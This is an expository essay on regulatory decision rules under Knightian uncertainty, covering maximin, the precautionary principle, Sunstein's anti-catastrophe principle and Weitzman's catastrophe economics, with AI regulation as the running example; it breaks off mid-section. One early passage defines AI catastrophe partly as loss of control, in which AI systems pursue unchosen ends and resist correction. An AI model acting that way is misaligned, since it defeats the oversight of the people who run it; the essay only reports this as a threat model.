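# Maximin and anti-catastrophe principles for regulating AI under Knightian uncertainty

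## Risk, uncertainty and the rules for choosing under them

When probabilities are unknown, the maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists and philosophers have argued over this rule since the middle of the twentieth century. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks public officials should follow it in a narrow set of cases. He also defends a looser idea that he named the anti-catastrophe principle, which calls for special precautions against catastrophic risks of unknown probability. The older examples in this literature are mostly environmental, such as climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein (2024) treats artificial intelligence as a possible further case.

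### Four states of knowledge

Writers usually explain risk and uncertainty with an urn of red and black balls, where drawing black means a loss. If the urn holds 50 of each, the chance of losing is one half. This is risk, because the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. If the chooser knows only that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls are black, and has no reason to prefer any number in that range, this is bounded uncertainty. If the proportion is wholly unknown, the chooser can still name both outcomes but cannot assign a probability to either, which is Knightian uncertainty. If the chooser has no idea what the urn contains, and so cannot even list the outcomes, this is ignorance.

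The boundaries between risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance are not sharp. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is practically a case of risk, and one known only to lie between 1% and 99% is barely distinguishable from Knightian uncertainty. The first nuclear bomb illustrates the difference between uncertainty and ignorance. Its builders worried that it might set off a reaction through the whole atmosphere, and they calculated that it would not. They could not have made such a calculation for a consequence that none of them had thought of. Terms also vary between fields. Some decision theorists call Knightian uncertainty "ignorance", and Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015), which opens a journal issue on legal decisions, gives "deep uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as further names for it.

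Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who proposed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to keep the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his account, the difference depends on whether a case belongs to a group. A fire insurer cannot tell whose house will burn, but it can use records of many houses to predict their total losses fairly well. Someone launching a new kind of business has no such group to learn from, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Regulators adopted Knight's terms mostly without his theory of profit, which was his reason for drawing the distinction. He argued that measurable risk does not prevent perfect planning, so only the unmeasurable kind could account for the gains and losses of real competition.

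John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention are uncertain. His remark about such matters, "We simply do not know," is the most quoted sentence on this kind of uncertainty. (The article appeared in February 1937, but Sunstein dates the remark to 1921, the year of Knight's book.) Keynes wrote that people cope by assuming that the future will resemble the present, assuming that current prices already reflect the future, or copying the majority. He had a low opinion of these habits and expected them to collapse without warning, but he accepted that people have to act.

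Officials cannot avoid uncertainty either. Weisbach gives the example of arsenic in drinking water. Nobody knows how harmful it is below a certain dose, and a study large enough to find out is not feasible, yet the US Environmental Protection Agency has to set a limit. Another agency must determine whether the flat-tailed horned lizard is threatened, although the only method of estimating its numbers, counting droppings, has been scientifically discredited.

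In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg imagined a test of whether people treat unknown chances differently from known ones. It offered a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. He expected many people to prefer betting on the known urn both when black wins and when red wins. Those choices imply that black and red each have a chance below one half in the other urn, which is impossible. Ellsberg still thought the preference reasonable, since people often kept to it after hearing the contradiction explained. The evidence that it is a stable trait looks weaker now. Weisbach reports a comparison in which the same subjects faced two versions of the experiment. About 12% showed a consistent dislike of unknown odds, and more than 60% chose almost at random.

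### Cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle

Cost-benefit analysis is the usual method for deciding whether a regulation is worth having. The analyst lists the rule's effects, puts a money value on each, multiplies the value of any uncertain effect by its probability, and recommends the rule if the benefits exceed the costs. For example, suppose a hypothetical safety rule costs $100 million and removes a 2% chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million, so the rule passes. Without an estimate of the accident's probability, the analyst could not calculate the expected benefit.

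The precautionary principle, the best-known alternative, is a family of rules that call for action against a possible harm before anyone has proven it. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule finds a shared theme in these rules, that the burden of uncertainty falls on whoever proposes the technology or policy that might be unsafe.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full proof does not justify inaction. The standard example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is unsettled. Few people object to that, partly because it leaves open how much to spend and on what. The strong form requires regulators to act against a possible serious harm even on thin evidence, requires those who want to go ahead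 to show first that the activity is safe, and gives little or no weight to the cost of the precaution. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, that the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Keeping a new drug off the market guards against its side effects but leaves the disease untreated, so a regulator who must prevent any possible serious harm could neither approve the drug nor block it.

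### What an AI catastrophe is

In the debate over AI, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of mass death or worse, with human extinction as the extreme case. People mainly have two routes to it in mind. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that their developers and operators did not choose, and nobody can stop or correct them. The other is misuse, in which a person or group uses a system to kill large numbers of people, for instance by getting its help with a pathogen. Officials can count the harms from something like biased hiring software as they accumulate and put them through an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. People disagree about whether that makes the risk Knightian, and an official who must rule on a new system cannot wait for them to agree before asking which rule of choice applies.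 In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) thinks that regulators who cannot carry out a standard cost-benefit analysis of a new technology might be drawn to maximin, though he considers it a bad rule for regulation in general.

### One decision under five rules

The table below illustrates the choice with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of benefit to society. A regulator can permit or restrict an AI system but does not know whether it will turn out to be safe or dangerous. Restriction still brings some benefit if the system is safe, because limited uses go ahead, and a small loss if it is dangerous.

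| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | +40 | −20 |

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Write *p* for the probability that the system is dangerous. Then:

- Permit: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Restrict: 40(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 40 − 60*p*

Permitting has the higher total when 60 is greater than 1,040*p*, which means *p* is below about 5.8%. At a 2% chance of danger, the totals are 78 for permitting and 38.8 for restricting. At 10%, they are −10 and 34. The better choice also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the worst outcome were −10,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.6%.

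The usual argument for expected value is that luck evens out over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts lower the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, then roughly a hundred fewer people will die each year. This argument is much weaker for a single decision with everything at stake, because later good luck can't make up for the loss. Knight similarly found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any case as wholly isolated, unless their whole fortune or life depended on it.

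Maximin needs no probabilities. The worst outcome of permitting is −1,000 and the worst outcome of restricting is −20, so the rule selects "restrict". John von Neumann first proposed it for games against an intelligent opponent, who will look for your weakest point, so you should make that point as strong as you can. The statistician Abraham Wald extended the rule to "games against nature", in which nobody is trying to make the worst happen. Much of the later suspicion of maximin comes from this extension. The rule also depends only on the worst outcome of each option. It would still select "restrict" if a safe system were worth a million instead of 100, and would do so even if the worst outcome of permitting were −21, one unit worse than that of restricting. The philosopher John Rawls therefore recommended it only under special conditions.

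Maximax, the opposite of maximin, picks the option whose best outcome is best. Here 100 beats 40, so the regulator permits. As a general policy, maximax looks like wishful thinking. It is easier to defend when two options have about the same downside and one has a far better upside, which is far from the case here.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, compares choices by their regret, meaning how much worse the outcome is than the best choice would have produced in the same circumstances. If the system is safe, permitting it is the best choice and carries no regret, while restricting it has a regret of 100 − 40 = 60. If the system is dangerous, restricting it is best, and permitting it has a regret of −20 − (−1,000) = 980. The rule picks the choice with the smaller maximum regret, so the regulator restricts, as under maximin. The two rules give different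 answers if a safe, permitted system is worth 1,100 instead of 100. The maximum regret of restricting is then 1,060, which is more than 980, so minimax regret favours permitting while maximin still favours restricting.

The principle of insufficient reason treats states with unknown probabilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Permitting is then worth (100 − 1,000)/2 = −450 and restricting (40 − 20)/2 = 10, which strongly favours restriction. But the result depends on how the possibilities are described, which can be arbitrary. An analyst could divide "safe" into seventeen separate ways of being safe. There are then eighteen states, danger gets a probability of 1/18, or about 5.6%, and the rule favours permitting, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

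So three of the five rules favor restriction, maximax favors permission, and expected value can't settle the choice until someone supplies a probability. The majority is not a reason to restrict, since other numbers in the table would produce a different split. To apply maximin or maximax, the regulator only needs to rank the outcomes from better to worse. The other three rules require knowing how much worse one outcome is than another, which is hard to state when one of the outcomes is the death of a great many people.

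For bounded uncertainty, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed an intermediate rule in 1989. A chooser with a range of probabilities works out each option's lowest expected value within that range, then takes the option for which this value is highest. Weisbach illustrates a drawback of such caution with a coin whose chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. One bet costs $50 and pays $110 on heads, and another has the same terms on tails. At least one of the two is a good bet whatever the true odds. But each has an expected loss of $6 at its own worst odds, so a chooser following the rule turns both down.

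The rule's answer for the AI table depends on the top of the probability range. If the regulator knows that the chance of danger is between 1% and 10%, the lowest expected value is −10 for permitting and 34 for restricting, so the regulator restricts. If the range is 1% to 5%, the lowest expected values are 45 for permitting and 37 for restricting, so the regulator permits. Plain maximin would restrict in both cases, because the worst outcome of permitting is −1,000 however small its probability. With a ceiling of 5%, the regulator does not need a special rule for uncertainty, since permitting has the higher expected value at every point in the range.

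## How Sunstein moved from cascades of fear to a principle against catastrophe

Sunstein's early writing on risk was mostly about governments that spend heavily on small dangers because the public is frightened. From 2005 he also defended special precautions against catastrophe. Part of that view had already appeared in his writing in 1999, and he kept criticising overreaction long after 2005.

### How a fear spreads

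People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It can explain why someone who has just watched a report on a plane crash decides to drive, but not why millions of people come to fear the same pesticide in the same month. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, put this down to the way people react to one another. (Timur Kuran is an economist who had earlier written about people hiding their real opinions in public.)

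In an informational cascade, people judge a danger by what others do. Suppose a household near a waste dump knows nothing about chemicals but sees that the neighbours have stopped drinking the water. It stops too, to be safe, and the next household then sees two families avoiding the tap. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to look callous, so the next person hears mostly alarm. An availability cascade combines the two, usually after some striking event. Every expression of worry makes the danger easier to call to mind and therefore more believable, which leads more people to express worry.

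A cascade can form without anyone being foolish. It is sensible to follow people who may know more, and most of us care what others think of us. Kuran and Sunstein thought that even the availability heuristic could be a reasonable tool for people who have no time to investigate every risk. As a group, though, a thousand worried people may look like a thousand pieces of evidence when nearly all of them are copying the first few. People with good information of their own may resist joining, and some cascades never spread beyond a single town or circle of activists.

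The article uses the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who understand the process well enough to start it deliberately. They can work for any cause. Environmental groups publicise Chernobyl, and corporations that want to limit lawsuits publicise exceptionally large damages awards. News organisations add to the effect, because an outlet that delays a frightening story to check it will lose its audience to a rival that doesn't. Kuran and Sunstein admitted in a footnote that they were doing something similar, since they had opened with vivid cases to convince readers of how persuasive such cases are.

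### Love Canal and Alar

Love Canal, a disused waterway near Niagara Falls, New York, is the longest of these cases. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses followed. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed. Local newspapers reported children with burns, nauseating smells and black sludge. Government tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged that they posed no threat and that the water was safe to drink.

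Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went from door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. The health department answered with studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it didn't explain the numbers and reassured nobody. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency. He wanted to move pregnant women and children under two, and the other residents asked why their health mattered less. Two weeks later the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

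By then scientists had begun to say that officials were overstating the danger, but this had little effect. In 1980 a government-commissioned study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and somebody leaked it before the EPA's peer review. It made the front page of the *New York Times*, although reviewers later found it flawed. A state panel reviewed the evidence and endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but that changed nothing. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. In the same year Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

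Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal trends in the residents' health. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that a significant risk at Love Canal remained unproven, which is a weaker claim than saying the site was safe. A defender of precaution could reply that nobody should have to prove harm before moving a school off a chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein's better argument is about how else the money could have been spent. Tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000. They thought campaigns and tax incentives for better diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year, for far less than Superfund cost.

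The Alar scare of 1989 was quicker. Growers used Alar to keep apples on the tree longer, and about 1% of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. Halfway through a two-year study by the manufacturer, rodents on high doses of UDMH had more tumours. From these results the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that about one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. On television, *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple with a skull and crossbones on it. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the council's estimate. But demand for apples had already collapsed, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump.

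The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year. Apple growers in Washington State alone had lost at least $125 million in six months. Children may not have benefited, since families eat fewer apples when prices rise. The science is not quite as one-sided as this story suggests. A United Nations panel found Alar harmless to people, but Kuran and Sunstein also cited a newspaper article according to which the alarm had rested on solid evidence.

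They picked these cases because the response went further than the evidence justified, so we cannot infer from them how often that happens. Their list of availability cascades also includes the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking, and they accepted that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A belief that spread by cascade may therefore still be true. Someone who calls the present fear of AI a cascade may well be right about how it spread, but would still have to examine the danger itself.

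### What they wanted governments to do

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to partly shield regulators from sudden public demands. The American constitution already does this a little, because one chamber of Congress cannot make law in a panic without the other's agreement. They proposed adding risk oversight and cost-benefit analysis in Congress, peer review in the executive branch, and a public website where anyone could look up the science on a given risk. They also saw a role for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, which Sunstein ran from 2009 to 2012.

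They cited a Harvard group's estimate that reallocating spending could save 60,000 more lives each year for the same money, or as many lives as now for up to $31 billion less.

Kuran and Sunstein also mildly favoured a more doubtful proposal, laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about perishable products. Twelve states had passed such laws, and Texas cattlemen had used one, without success, against the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey. Kuran and Sunstein conceded that the threat of a suit might also silence people who knew of a real hazard, in which case the laws would lead to deaths. This seems a serious drawback when insiders are likely to notice a danger first.

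They were not calling for less regulation, since one reason they gave for insulating officials was to let them act on significant risks that the public was ignoring. They also thought that people who have the facts roughly right may legitimately find one risk less acceptable than another of the same size.

The proposals assume that there are facts to get right. The estimates for Alar differed by a factor of sixty, but experts had tumour counts to argue about, and at Love Canal the EPA could analyse 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater. With evidence like this, a calm official using cost-benefit analysis can make better decisions than a frightened public. Neither the article nor its footnotes dealt with a possible disaster for which there are no measurements, and Sunstein's later work is largely an attempt to fill this gap.

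### Why strong precaution forbids everything

In 2002 Sunstein examined the precautionary principle. He accepted the weak version as plainly sensible and attacked the strong one, which some public statements had come close to endorsing. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists produced at a meeting in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

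In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objected to this version because regulation creates risks too. Besides withholding benefits, as with the delayed drug, it often replaces one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. If strict limits on arsenic make public water expensive, some households will go back to private wells, where the arsenic may be worse. Kuran and Sunstein had already described a similar case. After a TWA airliner crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, the government ordered new airport security at a direct cost of about $400 million a year, although nothing in the wreckage pointed to a bomb or a missile. Flying became slower and more expensive, and some people presumably drove instead, which is far more dangerous.

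Even the cost of a rule can count as a risk, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ran from $7 million to $50 million, and a careful study suggested $15 million. The proposed arsenic standard would have cost over $200 million a year, which means about 29 deaths a year at $7 million per death, 13 at $15 million, and 4 at $50 million. The standard might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six, so on some assumptions it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Sunstein did not endorse any of these figures, and researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths. But his argument only requires the link to be possible, since the possibility of harm is enough to trigger the strong principle. Applied literally, the principle forbids both adopting the arsenic rule and going without it.

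Sunstein argued that so many people find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. They notice the losses from a new technology more than the gains they would miss without it, and many assume that nature is benign. The availability heuristic also contributes. Sunstein (2002) named another cause in a separate article that year, *Probability Neglect*, which describes people who react to how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He added that the same people may treat some risks as if they did not exist, even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial.

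The paralysis argument is convincing against anyone who would prohibit every possible harm, but it is much weaker against someone who would accept smaller harms to guard against the largest one in view. Sunstein considered this reply in the case of global warming, where one might say that warming is far more dangerous than cutting emissions. He thought it suggested a sensible revision of the principle, in which officials would pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weigh the risks on all sides.

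He also rejected the suggestion that the precautionary principle might be maximin under another name. His reason was that people invoke the precautionary principle whether or not they can estimate probabilities, while the case for maximin applies only when they cannot. If people meant maximin, he wrote, they should discuss it directly and compare it with the alternatives, though he did not do so himself in that article.

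### The repair of 2005

Sunstein (2005) took up the task three years later in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*. He began by conceding that nobody doubts the sense of taking precautions. He then offered replacements for the principle he had criticised, one for catastrophic risks and another for irreversible harms. He also left room for a margin of safety against risks that would not be catastrophic but give some special reason for concern.

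Sunstein tied the first of these, the anti-catastrophe principle, to maximin from the start, writing that regulators who cannot assign probabilities "might well do best to follow maximin". His example was global warming. He argued that if aggressive measures are justified, one reason is that the harm could be catastrophic and scientists cannot yet assign probabilities to the worst cases.

This avoids the paralysis in two ways. First, the principle applies to far fewer dangers than the strong precautionary principle, which would have applied to Alar, arsenic and the apple growers' substitutes for Alar. Second, a regulator using maximin compares harms instead of objecting to all of them. In the invented example of the AI system, restricting it leads to a loss of 20 at worst. If that loss includes some damage to health, a strict precautionary regulator can neither permit the system nor restrict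 it. A regulator who follows maximin can restrict it, because permitting it could lead to a loss of 1,000. The regulator must be able to rank the worst cases, and maximin is much harder to apply if restriction could also end in disaster.

Sunstein still held his earlier concern when he wrote this, and the same chapter goes on to discuss how governments should respond to too much or too little public fear. But he was rather favorable to maximin, calling it "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present" and especially important for extremely bad outcomes.

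### From climate change to artificial intelligence

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, a 2006 law review article, Sunstein developed the repair into two principles, one for permanent harms and one for catastrophes, which he called the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. He was more guarded about maximin here. He thought that Knightian uncertainty existed but was rare, and he worked through four objections to using maximin under it: that the rule is trivial, that it assumes infinite risk aversion, that uncertainty does not exist, and that it hardly ever occurs in regulation. In his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he discussed terrorism alongside climate change and looked for a middle course between overreaction and neglect. He also criticized the one-percent doctrine, the idea that a 1% chance of a catastrophic threat calls for the same response as a certainty.

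Sunstein continued to warn about panic after 2005. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), written with the economist Richard Zeckhauser, argues that governments neglect probability just as individuals do, because the people who run them are human and answer to public pressure. Its examples include Love Canal and Alar, along with shark attacks and terrorism. Sunstein was still making his 1999 argument with cases he had used then, which is hard to reconcile with a conversion in 2005.

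In a 2020 article, Sunstein called maximin "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, because it would probably lower people's well-being. He allowed four exceptions. Two are cases where the worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely, and cases where it is unlikely but enormous. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may reach the same result as maximin in both. To take invented figures, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a precaution that removes it and costs less than that is worth taking even without maximin. The third exception is "fat tails", by which he means that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and the fourth is Knightian uncertainty. He thought these last two might occur together, and that both become difficult when removing the danger would also be very costly or would sacrifice very large gains.

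He also warned that a regulator who looks only at worst cases will overlook what he called miracles, the extraordinary benefits that some technologies have a small or unknown chance of producing.

*Averting Catastrophe* followed in 2021, during the pandemic. This short book argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst outcome is too disastrous to contemplate. Within about a year, Sunstein had published both a general rejection of maximin and a defence of its limited use. The two are compatible because he rejected maximin as a rule for regulation as a whole and defended it for only a small part.

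Sunstein discussed AI by name in his 2024 article on Knightian uncertainty. He noted that some people think AI creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, and asked what the right response would be if so. He considered 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as possible probabilities that AI will produce horrific harm in the next fifty years, and saw no basis for choosing among them. If that is right, strong precautions may be reasonable. But he warned that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He added that two older examples in the literature on maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. This should worry anyone who wants to add AI to the list, because intelligent people were once confident about those cases too.

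### Reversal or refinement

There is a good argument that Sunstein only refined his view. If people judge danger by the examples that come to mind, they will overrate a danger with vivid examples and underrate one with none. In 2002 he contrasted air travel, which frightens people, with heat waves and poor diet, which mostly do not. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases to remember, so the psychology that made him suspicious of the Alar scare also gives him a reason to expect people to neglect it. The position is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether people overrate or underrate the danger from AI, because there has been no AI catastrophe to remember, yet films and novels have given most people a vivid picture of one.

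His treatment of the theory also changed little. The four objections he discussed in 2006 reappear in 2024 in almost the same form, and he still rejected the claims that uncertainty does not exist and that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. He still thought that pure Knightian uncertainty was "pretty rare" in regulation, much as he had in 2006. Nor did he move steadily towards maximin. His most favourable general remark about it dates from 2005 and his most critical from 2020, although the first concerns only uncertainty and the second covers regulation in general.

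The evidence for a real shift is mostly in how Sunstein ended his 2024 article. He imagined that society had taken strong measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability and that they turned out to be more than it needed, and he commented, "well, so be it". By his own account, Love Canal was a case of excessive precaution, and in 1999 he had counted the lives that the money could have saved elsewhere. The 2024 remark applies only if the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown, and waiting for more information would be imprudent. A few pages earlier, he had also warned that a society that spent heavily on every potential catastrophe could end up in poverty. Even with these limits, he now preferred too much precaution to too little, though he had criticised excessive precaution for much of his career.

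Sunstein's confidence in experts also seems to have changed, at least for these cases. The 1999 remedy was to shield officials from public pressure so that they could consult the evidence. But when there is no evidence from which to derive a probability, shielded officials cannot estimate it any better than anyone else. In 2024 Sunstein still thought that officials could often compare the size of the possible gains and losses, and that this would give them some guidance. For the hardest cases he offered no rule, writing that somebody would have to make a judgment and that nothing in decision theory could specify what it should be.

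## Three versions of the anti-catastrophe principle, from weak to strong

Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* sets out three versions of the anti-catastrophe principle. In the weakest, officials count a possible catastrophe at its full expected value, however unlikely it is. A stronger version adds a premium to that value, because a catastrophe does harm beyond the deaths it causes directly. The strongest applies maximin where nobody can assign probabilities.

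### Full value for unlikely disasters

Suppose officials face three dangers. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last is certain to kill 200. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 200 expected deaths in each case. Sunstein valued a life at $6 million, so removing any one of these dangers is worth up to $1.2 billion.

Formally, this adds nothing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It is worth stating as a principle only because officials often treat a very small probability as zero. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster this way, and that some of the government's climate models left out extreme warming. When he wrote, he found no public regulatory assessment that tried to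 put a value on preventing pandemics or bioterrorism, or on regulating hostile AI.

Sunstein also asked 176 law students to rank a one-in-a-million risk to 200 million people against a one-in-ten risk to 2,000 people. Both come to 200 expected deaths, so by expected value neither should rank higher. Only 36% of the students gave that answer, while 41% gave higher priority to the smaller, likelier disaster and 22% to the larger one.

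This is a little surprising because *Probability Neglect* mainly described the opposite tendency. Perhaps the students responded this way because they saw only numbers, without a frightening image such as a skull and crossbones on an apple. Some may also have reasonably doubted that anyone could know a risk to be one in a million. A single hypothetical question put to law students can't separate these explanations, but it does suggest that people may neglect an improbable catastrophe when nothing makes it vivid, the error the expected-value version is supposed to correct.

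Sunstein's other reason to expect neglect is political. Precautions cost money now, but most of the benefit comes later, perhaps after the officials who paid for them have left office, so officials are tempted to delay. Phillips-Robins adds the economic point that protection against a pandemic or climate change also benefits those who refuse to pay for it, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. These are good reasons to expect governments to spend too little, but they do not show how much more to spend. They also apply mainly before the public becomes frightened. At Love Canal, residents were already frightened, so officials could benefit politically as soon as they acted.

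### A premium for what follows

If 200 million people died in one disaster, the damage would probably be greater than if the same number died over many years and in many places. Hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail, which would kill or impoverish people who had survived the disaster. Sunstein's premium is meant to cover these secondary losses, with social collapse as the extreme case. Under this version, the one-in-a-million danger to 200 million people deserves more than $1.2 billion, although its expected direct deaths are no higher than those of the other two dangers.

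If an analyst can predict that a pandemic will cause a famine, the famine deaths already belong in the expected value, and adding a premium for them would count them twice. The premium makes sense for losses that the analyst has good reason to expect but cannot list individually. It could also express plain risk aversion, as when a household buys fire insurance for more than its expected loss. This separate justification would apply even if the analyst had listed every secondary loss.

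### Both versions applied to AI

As an illustration, if AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8,000 deaths, or $48 billion at Sunstein's figure of $6 million a life. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be 8 deaths, or $48 million. If it were 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million deaths, or $480 trillion, which is several times the world's annual output.

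The last figure shows that the method fails for large risks. Economists infer the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At $6 million a life, a 1% risk of death implies a payment of $60,000 per person, which most people in the world don't have. The calculation therefore has to allow for limits on what people can pay.

The economist Martin Weitzman supplied a way of doing this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which compared a society facing its own destruction with a person deciding how much to pay for a lower chance of dying. If *q* is the probability of the catastrophe and λ is the value of a life, measured in multiples of a year's consumption per person, then under a standard assumption about risk aversion, the share of consumption worth paying to remove the danger is *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ). This share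 can approach 100% but never exceed it. For an ordinary individual, λ is very roughly 100. For what Weitzman called the value of "statistical civilization", it is presumably much higher, and he tried 1,000.

| Chance of a life-ending catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% |

Weitzman published only the 83% figure, and the other entries follow from his equations. If the risk of extinction is one in a million, eliminating it would justify only a small sacrifice of consumption on either valuation. If the risk is one in 200, eliminating it would justify giving up a third of consumption or most of it, depending on the valuation. These figures assume that the risk is removed entirely, which no actual rule achieves. A licensing scheme that cut the risk from two in a million to one in a million would be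 worth about as much as removing a one-in-a-million risk entirely, and a scheme that left the risk unchanged would be worth nothing, however terrible the catastrophe.

The cost of extinction is at least as hard to settle as its probability. In a 2004 book on catastrophes, the judge Richard Posner put it at $600 trillion, which he called a minimum. Phillips-Robins reports that many other estimates are far higher. Posner's figure comes to $75,000 for each of 8 billion people. At that price, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth only $600 million, an eightieth of the $48 billion above. But both amounts count only people now alive, or not much more. If extinction also prevents a further 100 billion people from ever living, and their lives count equally, the one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 expected deaths to the equivalent of 108,000. Ethicists have long disputed whether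 lives that never begin should count at all, and cost-benefit analysis cannot settle the question.

Sunstein's premium has a more modest effect. If officials doubled the weight of every death in a catastrophe, the 8,000 expected deaths would count as 16,000, as if the probability were two in a million. A premium of this size would change a decision only when the costs and benefits were already close. The premium also suits some AI disasters better than others. An engineered pathogen that killed 200 million people would leave survivors to suffer the collapse of their institutions. Extinction would leave no survivors to suffer such secondary losses, so the extra weight has to come from the loss of humanity's future. Some researchers think this loss makes extinction far worse than a disaster that kills most people but lets the rest recover. Phillips-Robins finds the view plausible, but he analyses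 both kinds of disaster together because policies against one generally guard against the other.

### Fat tails

So far each catastrophe has had a single size and probability. Real dangers come in a range of sizes, and the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. Statisticians call the extreme end of this range the tail. A tail is thin if the probability falls so quickly that an analyst can ignore extreme outcomes, and fat if it falls slowly enough that even much larger outcomes remain possible, though rare.

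Height has thin tails. About 95% of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and nobody on record has reached 9 ft. Phillips-Robins shows that stock prices have fat tails by comparing monthly changes in the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2021 with a bell curve of the same average and spread. The curve predicts a largest gain of about 16% and a largest loss of about 15%, but the actual extremes were a gain of 50.3% and a loss of 26.4%. Wars, earthquakes and pandemic death tolls also have fat tails.

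(This usual meaning is weaker than the one Sunstein gave the term in 2020. In a fat-tailed distribution a worse outcome is normally still less likely than a milder one, but its probability falls slowly.)

Fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves can look alike in the range where there is evidence. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted one curve of each type to the same estimates of how far the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 6°C, the fat-tailed curve gave 6% and the thin-tailed curve gave 2%. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed curve still gave 1.4%, while the thin-tailed curve gave about seven in ten million, or 20,000 times less. An analyst who chose between the curves for convenience would therefore have decided, without noticing,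 whether catastrophic warming mattered to the analysis.

### The dismal theorem

A fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. For example, a loss of 1 unit might have a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 units a probability of 1/4, a loss of 4 units a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability were instead divided by four each time the loss doubled, each addition would be half the one before and the total would be finite.

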